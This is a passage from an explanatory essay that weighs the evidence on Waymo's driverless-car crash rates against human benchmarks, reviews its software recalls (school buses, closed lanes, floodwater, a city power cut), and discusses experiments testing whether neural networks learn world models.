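Waymo published its method in peer-reviewed papers, including a comparison covering 56.7 million miles in 2025. Two newer studies, which *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted, examine how time and location change the human crash rate (Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*). The data page can't yet adjust for time of day, because its human mileage is an annual average. People crash more per mile late at night, so if Waymo does more of its driving at night than people do, the benchmark makes Waymo look slightly worse than it should. This may be the case, since 41 per cent of the Waymo crashes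 in the Institute's study happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of the human ones.

### Choices that change the result

The comparison can reverse depending on which crashes are counted. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes on public roads in the Institute's data, counting even the slightest bumps. That is 7.4 per million miles, 83 per cent above the human rate of police-reported crashes. If we count only the 25 crashes marked as a definite "yes", Waymo's rate is 88 per cent below the human one. Both figures are correct, but the first comparison is unfair because it sets every scrape a company must report against only those human crashes that reached the police.

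Towing is also a misleading measure of severity, even though it seems more objective. Operators send a truck for any driverless car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless car needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did, although driverless cars are usually standing still when someone hits them.

Many driverless cars are also empty, so they have nobody inside to injure. Of the 64 Waymos in the Institute's crashes, 31 were empty. In Jang's comparison, someone was hurt in 28 per cent of crashes involving a driverless car and 66 per cent of those involving a human driver. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44 per cent. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 per cent of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers, although cars with passengers may also take different routes from empty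 ones. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This is a good answer, because empty seats can't explain why there are fewer hard impacts.

Differences in road type are harder to correct for. Leaving out motorways removes the most obvious mismatch, since 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on them. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human crashes. Waymo probably did more of its driving on slow streets, where impacts are gentler. The Institute could not correct for this because it had no mileage figures by speed limit. Waymo's weighting by location should correct for part of it.

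Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car on the road, with modern brakes and sensors, so some of their advantage might come from the vehicle rather than the software. Insurance data suggest that this effect is small. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study in which the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Bodily-injury claims were 92 per cent lower for Waymo than for all human drivers, and 90 per cent lower than for people driving recent models with driver-assistance features.

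Waymo's crash rate reflects the work of its remote staff as well as its software. Waymo says the staff's help is part of the reason it could expand safely. The federal records don't help separate the staff's contribution from the software's. They list Cruise's driverless cars as having a remote operator and Waymo's as having none, although both companies used remote staff, and they don't distinguish remote advice from remote steering.

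### Is the average driver too low a bar?

The human crash rate includes crashes by people who were drunk, texting or half asleep. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating this rate doesn't make a driverless car "safe", because the comparison is with how people drive on average, not how well they could drive.

Waymo has compared its cars with a sober, attentive driver in simulation, using a model of such a driver. It can't calculate a crash rate for real ones because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. If impaired or inattentive drivers accounted for half of all injury crashes but almost none of the miles, the assumption least favourable to Waymo, removing them would halve the benchmark from 3.77 to about 1.9. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 64 per cent lower. On the same assumption about miles, the drivers removed would have to account for 82 per cent of injury crashes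 to cancel Waymo's advantage, or 68 per cent of crashes of every severity on the Institute's figures. So Waymo's cars are very probably better than the ordinary sober driver at avoiding injury crashes, but perhaps by much less than the headline figure. How they compare with an excellent driver is unknown.

Other critics want a different comparison. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard". It points out that crash counts don't include Waymos blocking emergency vehicles, passing school buses or stopping in bike lanes. It also cites a finding that Waymos spend nearly 15 per cent more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars, and an estimate by the transport researcher Todd Litman that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers.

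Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices (GHSA), takes the opposite view. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complained that people expect driverless cars "to be flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" with so many deaths.

The right benchmark depends on what a driverless taxi replaces. If it replaces an average person driving the same streets, the right comparison is the average for all drivers, including drunk ones, because their crashes are among those that would otherwise have happened. The extra miles the taxis drive empty are a minor objection in that case, because on Waymo's injury figures, its cars would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. If the passenger would otherwise have taken a bus or had a professional driver, the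 average motorist is too low a standard. Neither answer helps much in judging intelligence, for which the most informative comparison would be with a competent driver who is paying attention.

### Other operators

This evidence doesn't establish that driverless cars in general are safer than people. Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, is the best counterexample. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco and found Waymo's driverless cars below the human benchmark and Cruise's significantly above it. Cruise's driverless cars also did worse than test cars with a safety driver on board. Cruise took them off the road in October 2023, after one of them dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path.

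Teoh and colleagues judged 41 of Cruise's driverless crashes possibly serious enough to report. They did not calculate a rate because Cruise's mileage was not available to them in the form they needed. Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, had 10 such crashes in the data, also over an unknown distance. If these followed the general pattern of Zoox's testing, nearly all happened with a person on board. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies have to report their crashes but not their miles, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage.

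Tesla's unsupervised taxis are too recent to appear in the Institute's study, which ended in 2024. Tesla has years of crash data from its Level 2 software, but those data can't show what the software would do without a supervising driver. A count of the unsupervised taxis' crashes is hard to interpret without their mileage, broken down by place. For example, ten crashes would be a poor record over a million miles but an excellent one over 50 million.

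Chinese services such as Baidu's Apollo Go are even harder to judge. The American reporting order doesn't apply to driving in China, and there seems to be no public comparison of those fleets with local drivers as detailed as the Institute's. A company's total of safe journeys is no substitute, because it doesn't show what counts as a crash or how often human drivers crash on the same streets.

Jang's method needs no mileage, so it can cover every company that files American crash reports, but it supports only a limited conclusion about companies other than the dominant operator. When that operator is excluded, driverless cars still hit the vehicle in front about 14 times for every 100 times that someone hit them. The confidence interval runs from 0 to 45, all well below the human figure. But a company whose cars crashed very often could have the same ratio, because the ratio describes the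 mix of crashes and not their number.

A Level 4 design doesn't guarantee good driving either. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a track in Michigan. It showed only 6 of the 14 competencies they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. Waymo's record is evidence about Waymo's engineering and operations, and a shared Level 4 label isn't enough reason to expect the same record from another system.

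### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even a huge fleet provides little evidence about them. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to provide enough evidence. Suppose a car has a chance F of a fatal failure in each mile.

1. Its chance of getting through one mile without a fatal failure is 1 − F, and its chance of getting through n miles is (1 − F)^n.
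2. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below F, we need a clean run so long that a car with rate F would manage it only 5 per cent of the time. So (1 − F)^n = 0.05.
3. Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F).
4. ln(0.05) is about −3.0, and ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F when F is tiny. So n = 3.0/F.

In 2013, the year Kalra and Paddock used, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. With F = 1.09 × 10^−8, the formula gives about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At its stated pace of more than 4 million miles a week, Waymo would cover it in less than 16 months.

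For Waymo, the formula requires only about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, not 275 million. The higher figure, which is close to Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles, is based on deaths per mile on all American roads, whereas the Institute counted vehicles involved in fatal crashes on city streets. Human drivers had 4,895 such vehicles in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million, and the formula gives the lower threshold at that rate.

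The Institute's study period fell far short even of that. Companies reported no fatal crash of a Level 4 car from 2021 to 2024. But human drivers would have averaged only 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles, and a fleet exactly as dangerous would have had none about a third of the time (e^−1.1 = 0.33). The absence of fatal crashes was therefore very weak evidence that Waymo's cars were less deadly than human drivers.

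Waymo vehicles have since been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after a second car hit the rider. Waymo's software does not appear to have caused either crash. Both count in the comparison because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were not at fault in fatal crashes.

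Each fatal crash raises the number of miles needed. The 3.0 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one such crash and 6.3 after two. At the human rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles, one crash would require about 215 million miles and two about 286 million. Waymo's total in June 2026 lay between those figures, so its record would pass the test with one fatal crash but not with two. The company doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, and it says it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

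Showing that a rate is below some limit is also much easier than measuring it precisely. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths, since (1.96/0.2)^2 = 96. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that means 8.8 billion miles, or more than 40 years at 4 million miles a week. A safer fleet would need even longer. The software would have changed by then, and Waymo's current total already combines many versions. A pooled rate describes the service over the whole period, so applying it to the latest version assumes that updates have not made the driving worse.

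Indirect evidence makes a lower death rate likely. Waymo's cars rarely have crashes with serious injuries. The company also reports that in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But the simulations are Waymo's own, and they replay crashes that people had, so they can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

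These figures exclude the best-known death caused by a self-driving system. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe. The car had a human supervisor at the wheel, so it was not driverless, and the federal reporting order did not yet exist.

### Why the cars crash less

According to the crash data, Waymo's cars have had far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers on city streets within the company's operating area, and far fewer that injured anyone. None of the cities covered gets much snow, so the data don't show how the cars would drive in it.

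The crash figures also don't explain why the cars do so well. Eric Teoh, the lead author of the Institute's study, told Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) that the cars don't get distracted or drunk and, as far as he knows, don't speed. A car doesn't need to understand traffic deeply to have these advantages. If drink, distraction and speeding accounted for about two thirds of human crashes, a machine that understood traffic no better than a sober, attentive person could match the Institute's 68 per cent reduction by avoiding all three.

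Waymo argues that its cars could not have such low crash rates unless they could handle many of the difficult situations that people face. That is right as a claim about reliable performance. The most impressive result is at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles against an expected 404. Avoiding those crashes often means predicting what another driver will do, which is what a world model is for. But never running a red light also helps, and a car could avoid many of these crashes by choosing routes with fewer difficult turns.

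In Jang's data on crashes between vehicles crossing each other's paths, the driverless car was already stationary in 20 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent for human drivers. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the figures were 65 and 6 per cent. Some of those driverless cars may have stopped because they had predicted the other vehicle's path, and others because their software stops the car whenever its estimates are uncertain. Crash reports record only that the car was stationary, not why it had stopped.

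## Reports of failures: what particular mistakes show

Recall reports are more useful than crash records for finding out why a driverless car made a mistake, because the manufacturer has to describe the fault and the remedy. Waymo has filed several since December 2025. None required taking the cars to a garage, because Waymo owns them and can update their software or restrict where they drive. The filings describe several different faults. Some of the mistakes look absurd, but not all of the faults suggest that the car understands nothing.

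### The school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and swings out its stop arm, because children may be about to cross the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. Schools in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta documented six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car drove past while a student was still in the road, according to a letter from the school district's lawyer quoted by Michigan Public (2025). No car hit anyone in these incidents.

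Waymo explained the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, in December 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to clear the way.

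The cars had noticed the buses. They had usually begun to obey the signal, and then misjudged what the bus was doing. A bus with its stop arm out is not about to move, so a person who knows what the arm is for would not try to get out of its way. This counts against the car having a good world model of that situation. But it does not fit the claim that the car was only matching patterns very well, because a system that had only learned to stay put whenever it saw a stop arm would have done better than one that tried to forecast the bus's next move.

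Waymo's fix, which reached every car by 17 November 2025, prioritises waiting for a school bus over keeping out of its way. That should prevent the illegal passing whether or not the prediction improves. Waymo told Axios that it believed its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November and asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times.

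At least one later case had a different cause, a wrong answer from a person. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. Its software then sent Waymo's remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them while the Waymo was waiting. The software was right to stop, but its need for help was still a partial failure.

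On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The regulator said that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when the remedy was supposedly complete. Waymo replied that its cars have had no citations for such incidents since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Both statements can be true. Police do not cite every violation, and most of the later incidents may have happened before March.

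"A majority" is also weaker evidence than it seems, because NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents or their dates. Suppose there were 100 incidents, with 40 of them, or 4.4 a week, in the nine weeks between the faulty release and the end of the fix. If the other 60 were spread over the next 35 or so school weeks, the rate fell to 1.7 a week, and the remedy helped a good deal. If NHTSA stopped counting at the end of January, the 60 happened within about eight school weeks, and the rate rose to 7.5 a week. The fleet was growing at the same time, which would make either result look a little worse than it was.

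### How often people pass school buses

Human drivers often break this rule. In the latest national survey, 101,334 school bus drivers counted 56,024 vehicles passing them illegally on one day of the 2025–26 school year, or 0.55 per bus, according to School Bus Fleet's *2026 NASDPTS Survey* (2026). Scaled up to every bus and a 180-day school year, that is 38.4 million violations. The rate per bus was the lowest since the survey began in 2011. Texas seems to be worse than average. *Survey: Stopped Texas School Buses Were Illegally Passed an Average of 1.3 Times* reported 1.3 violations per bus driver on a single day in April 2024, when the national figure was 0.68.

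An average Texas bus would therefore collect 19 violations, the same number as Austin's Waymo cases, in about 15 school days. The totals are not comparable, because there are vastly more human drivers than Waymos. A fair comparison requires the number of violations per stopped bus encountered, which nobody has published for either group.

A very rough substitute is violations per mile. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so 38.4 million violations come to nearly 12 per million miles. If Waymo was driving a million miles a month in Austin that autumn, which is a guess based on its later total there, 19 violations in three and a half months come to about 5 per million. With half that mileage, the two rates would be about the same. The comparison also favours people, because many of their miles are on motorways, where school buses don't stop. So Waymos were quite possibly passing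 buses less often than Texans, even while they had the fault. The fault would still be worth fixing, since neither distraction nor hurry could excuse it.

### Closed lanes

Waymo's trouble with motorway construction has lasted longer. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. One passenger told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" where the lanes merged.

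A careful person would have followed the diversion, and one who entered a closed lane by mistake would probably have slowed on seeing the cones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that in the Bay Area cases the software had put too much weight on avoiding other motorway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. In Phoenix, it said, the cars did not recognise the signs. Waymo took the cars off motorways, changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight and slow the cars when uncertain, and resumed service on 25 June. It also gave remote staff more scope to help and improved its records of planned closures.

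The remedy did not stop the incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Around the same time, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were weaving across the lanes to hold traffic back. California barred Waymo from its motorways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that nobody was hurt at the construction site and no car hit anything (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then withdrew from motorways everywhere and filed a new recall for 4,488 vehicles. It filed a second recall the same day because cars did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

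At least one account describes how a person responded to a moving roadblock. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan recalls meeting one soon after moving to California and being "plenty confused". He slowed down and stayed behind the police anyway, because he reasoned that an officer swerving with lights on probably doesn't want to be passed. He had no more experience of roadblocks than the car, and perhaps less, but he had a good idea of what police officers are usually trying to do.

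### Floods and dark traffic lights

The simplest case is that of an empty Waymo that came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to get through, slowed down and drove into it. A sensible driver would have turned round, though many people do drive into floodwater, and some drown. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, while it worked on a permanent remedy, kept them off fast roads at times and places where flooding was likely.

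Perception seems to have worked here, since the car detected the danger. Slowing down is a good response to most hazards, including puddles, but a bad one to water that can float a car. Waymo's description doesn't show whether the software had no way to predict what deep water would do, or could predict it but had too high a threshold for stopping.

The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 produced the opposite error, too much caution. Nearly a third of the city was dark, and cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). The software already had the right rule, to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But it sometimes asked remote staff to confirm, and Waymo acknowledged in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that so many requests arrived together that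 a backlog formed. Most people would have crept up to the junction and taken turns. Waymo suspended the service, and afterwards began sending its cars word of regional power cuts so that they would cross more decisively.

We can learn little from this failure about what any one car understood. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step when it had few cars, and the step had worked in smaller power cuts. Some of the stalled cars were also blocking one another. A comment from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, suggested that such blockages are hard to sort out when the system treats each car as independent. A human driver stuck behind another would get out and talk to the other driver.

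The same evening also provides evidence of success. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Nobody filmed those crossings for the news, although driving through a junction without lights in a city full of stranded traffic is fairly unusual. However, the figure is Waymo's own, and it doesn't separate out the crossings where a car needed an answer from a human first. The encounter with the bus in Austin on 12 January is a smaller example, but the evidence is better because the bus's cameras recorded it. The Waymo correctly stopped and waited, while four other vehicles went past, until it received the wrong advice.

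### Marcus and the edge cases

The best-known argument from failures like these is older than all of them. In August 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, wrote that safety in a driverless car depends too much on "the vagaries of data, and not enough on reasoning". He was repeating a case he had made since 2016, which runs roughly like this:

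1. A system that learns from examples does well when what it meets resembles those examples.
2. The world never stops producing situations that don't, which engineers call edge cases.
3. People deal with edge cases by common sense. Someone who has hardly ever seen a parade can still see that there are a lot of people about and decide to wait.
4. Driverless cars can't reason in this way.
5. So whether a car is safe in an unusual situation depends on whether something similar happened to be in its data.

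Marcus had recent examples of failures. California had just allowed Cruise and Waymo to operate all over San Francisco at any hour, an expansion he called an accident waiting to happen. Within a week, a driverless car had got stuck in wet concrete. Ten others had stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their base.

He was soon proved right about Cruise, whose cars stopped operating on public roads that October. He has so far been wrong about Waymo on injuries, which matter most to passengers, since its cars have far fewer injury crashes than people do. Edge cases evidently have not caused enough injuries to outweigh that advantage. Perhaps they are too rare, or perhaps a car can get through most of them safely without understanding the situation, by keeping its distance and braking in time. Waymo's vision-language model may also help with rare scenes.

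His diagnosis also fits the filings only in part. School buses and roadworks are not unusual, and Waymo must have had thousands of examples of both. "Edge case" is a poor description of the school-bus and flood failures, because the software detected what mattered and then responded wrongly. More examples of buses might not have helped.

Marcus could reply that this shows a lack of common sense, because seeing the bus and the water is easy, but a driver needs reasoning to tell which consideration matters. The closed lanes are the strongest evidence for his view here. A sign on a ramp, a row of cones and a police car zigzagging across the road all mean that nobody should drive there for the moment. Someone who understands that doesn't need to learn each case separately. Waymo's cars missed the signs in April, the cones in May and the police in November, after a remedy meant to make them better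 at construction zones. The company has responded to floods, and now to closed lanes, by keeping its cars away from the places where the problem arises, which is responsible but does not teach the software the general idea it lacks.

The cars may nevertheless have some version of the idea but apply it unreliably. They presumably drive round most closures without incident. Eleven failures in about six weeks would be a high rate if the fleet met a hundred closed lanes, but a low one if it met a hundred thousand.

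### Human mistakes and strange ones

People also make characteristic mistakes. They drive drunk, look at their phones, and illegally pass school buses 38.4 million times a year. Few people would conclude from this that human drivers don't understand what a school bus is. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point about strange errors also applies to self-driving cars. A mistake that no person would make may show only that the car's strengths and weaknesses differ from ours.

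People also pass stopped school buses, but we have a reason to be more forgiving of them. We can ask a driver why she did it. She will probably say that she was late or didn't see the bus, and she will be able to explain what the stop arm is for. We put the mistake down to inattention because we have other evidence that she understands. For a car, the other evidence is mostly more driving, and a car doesn't get tired or rush because it is late. So if a car detected everything relevant and still passed the bus, that is somewhat stronger evidence of a gap in its model than the same mistake would be in a person.

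Some of these errors also resemble mistakes people make. A nervous learner might well think she was holding up a bus and ought to move. Her instructor would explain once why she shouldn't, and would expect her to apply the same reasoning when a police officer held up a hand. Whether a correction carries over to related cases is a better sign of understanding than whether the original mistake was a human one. Waymo's problems with closed lanes that autumn are discouraging evidence about whether its corrections carry over.

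### What the reports leave out

Most of these cases come without a count of how often the cars faced the same situation, and some failures are more likely to be reported than others. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation based on a single media report. Austin's school buses have cameras on their stop arms, so the city's 19 cases partly reflect good record-keeping, and a district without cameras might have had more without knowing of any. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, noted that a few pet deaths had damaged public trust in Waymo despite its crash statistics. Company figures have the opposite bias, since Waymo had good reason to publish its 7,000 crossings but no reason to publish how many cars froze.

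Even a perfect count would not reveal the cause, and several different faults can send a car past a school bus:

| Possible cause | What the car's records should show | What to change in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The software did not register the stop arm or the flashing lights | Make the signals easier to see |
| Missing data | It registered them, but predicted badly for this unusual bus or road layout | Use a common bus on an ordinary street |
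| A poor rule | It registered them, but gave some other aim more weight than waiting | Remove the other aim |
| Bad advice | It asked the remote staff and received a wrong answer | Supply the right answer |

Waymo's recall reports give only the company's conclusions, in a sentence or two. For each incident, an outside investigator would want the list of objects the software had detected, its forecast of what the bus would do, the alternatives it evaluated and the weight given to each, and any messages to staff. Waymo has these records, and its simulator can replay a real scene with one thing changed. It would also help to know whether the previous version of the software made the same mistake in the same scene. Waymo could answer that for the autumn 2025 incidents, because it traced the fault to one release.

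Those details would identify the broken part, which is what a regulator needs. To find out whether the car understands why it should wait, engineers would have to change the scene so that a rule about buses no longer applies but a person would still see a reason to be careful. They could replace the school bus with an ice-cream van and have a child stand beside it, looking across the road. A driver who understands that stop arms are meant to protect children would slow down for the van too.

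## Experiments on what machines have learned

Only Waymo can replay its cars' mistakes with one thing changed, but researchers can run similar tests on networks they train themselves. They pick a task whose structure they already know, such as a street map or a law of physics, and train a network until it performs almost perfectly. Then they test whether it has learned that structure or a shortcut that produces the right answers.

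### Directions without a map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network used in chatbots, to give directions in Manhattan. The networks never received a map.

1. The researchers took the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides and computed routes on a map with 4,580 intersections. One set of routes was the shortest possible, another was the shortest given made-up traffic, and a third wandered at random.
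2. They wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions.
3. They trained a separate network on each set to predict the next direction.
4. They tested the networks on pairs of start and destination that did not appear in the training data.

The networks did very well on the usual measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips.

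Making legal moves is a weak test of what a program has learned, though. Connect 4 could be played on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the game would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues therefore added two stricter tests. If two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, a network that has learned the map should accept the same onward routes after both. If they reach different intersections, it should accept some onward routes after one but not the other. The researchers also simulated detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one.

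| Training routes | Recognising the same place (0 to 1) | Telling places apart (0 to 1) | Trips completed, no detours | 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

A rough calculation suggests that the first network failed on most trips with even one detour, whereas a driver who knew the streets would find another way. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about 68 per cent of trips (0.99^38) would have no detour, and the network completed 69 per cent.

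The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by the directions. Even the map from the network trained on random routes had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors could not explain this, because when the researchers put errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

The network trained on random routes evidently learned the streets better than those trained on shortest routes or on routes that accounted for traffic. It also had the most data, about three times as much as the traffic network. But the traffic network had ten times as much data as the shortest-route network and did no better, so variety probably mattered more than quantity. A real driverless taxi would not get lost in this way, because it carries a map. But a network might learn to drive in traffic the way these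 networks learned Manhattan, and cope only until something forces it off the usual path.

### Orbits without gravity

A year later, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law of gravity. Kepler could already predict a planet's position by fitting an ellipse to its orbit. Newton's law also gives the force on the planet, and it applies to objects that don't move in ellipses.

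1. The researchers simulated 10 million sets of orbits and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position.
2. They made 100 small sets of new problems. The answers depended in a simple way on the quantities that Newton's laws use, which are the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
3. They trained a separate copy of the network on each set and compared the copies' answers for other orbits. If the network had organised what it learned around Newton's quantities, the copies should have treated physically similar situations alike.
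4. They trained the network further to predict the force itself, then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions.

The original network predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how well predictions fit, and 1 is a perfect fit.) But the copies often gave similar answers for very different physical situations, and different answers for similar ones. The force formula should have been

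F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the best fit was instead F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance makes no difference at all. Five samples gave five different formulas, all of them nonsense. The test was not impossibly hard, because a simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

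In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated codes, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Without an accurate measure of distance, it was very unlikely to find a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues supplied ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that the network learned to recover from small errors. They then varied how many past positions it could use.

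The researchers tested what each network had learned using probes, which are simple formulas fitted to read a quantity off a network's internal numbers. For the network given 100 past positions, the probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (0.9). For the network given only two, they recovered the force with an R² of 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. The first network had therefore learned to describe orbits by their shape, as Kepler did, while the second had learned to use force, as Newton did.

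The reason is visible in the arithmetic of motion. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

To predict the next position from the last two, a network needs only the acceleration, which depends on the force. A network whose memory is limited to two positions therefore almost has to compute the force. But the researchers had to know some physics to choose that limit, and it made long-range predictions worse, because a network with 100 positions can average out the noise. Anyone who chose between the two networks by their predictions would have picked the Keplerian one, which had the longer memory.

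This is a good reason not to conclude from the 2025 experiment that transformers can't learn physical laws. It also strengthens that experiment's main lesson, that accurate prediction doesn't reveal what a network has learned. An ellipse is a good model of a planet's orbit while the planet has one sun, but if another star came close, only the force law would still work.

### The brake light

A network that learns to drive by imitation can mistake an effect of the driver's action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two identical networks learn from recordings of a human driver, in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. One network receives a picture of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same picture with the dashboard covered.

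Braking lasts more than an instant, so in the recordings a lit brake light is an excellent sign that the driver will be braking a moment later. The first network can predict the driver very well by learning to brake when the light is on. This fails on the road because the light comes on only if the car brakes, and the car brakes only if the light is on, so the car doesn't brake when a pedestrian steps out. The second network has to find the pedestrian in the picture, and it drives well although it has less information.

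*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still uses the example and describes the hazard on the road as the common cause of the braking and the light. An imitator that never takes control cannot find out which of the two to copy.

The brake light is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues measured the same effect in games and simple control tasks. In Pong, they printed the player's previous move on the screen as a number. A network given this number predicted the expert's moves better than one without it, but played worse. They also cited an experiment with simulated driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network given the car's recent path, which shows what the driver has just been doing, predicted the driver's actions better than a network without it. When it drove, it covered 54 per cent of the other network's distance and averaged 6.5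 collisions instead of 3.4, though the number of collisions varied a great deal.

They addressed this by letting the learner experiment. If a scene has n features, and each may or may not be a reason for the driver's action, there are 2^n possible sets of reasons. They trained one network that could act on any chosen set. Then they either let it try different sets and kept those that earned the most reward, or asked the expert what to do in situations where the sets led to the most different actions. A car that ignored the brake light would stop for pedestrians and so earn more reward.

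On two control tasks, trying out the sets brought performance close to that of a network without the misleading cue, within tens of attempts. It also worked well in Pong, where the 30 features allow over a billion sets, because the researchers estimated the value of each feature separately instead of trying every set. Asking the expert didn't work in the Atari games. The researchers tested neither method on real driving, where the separate features are much harder to identify.

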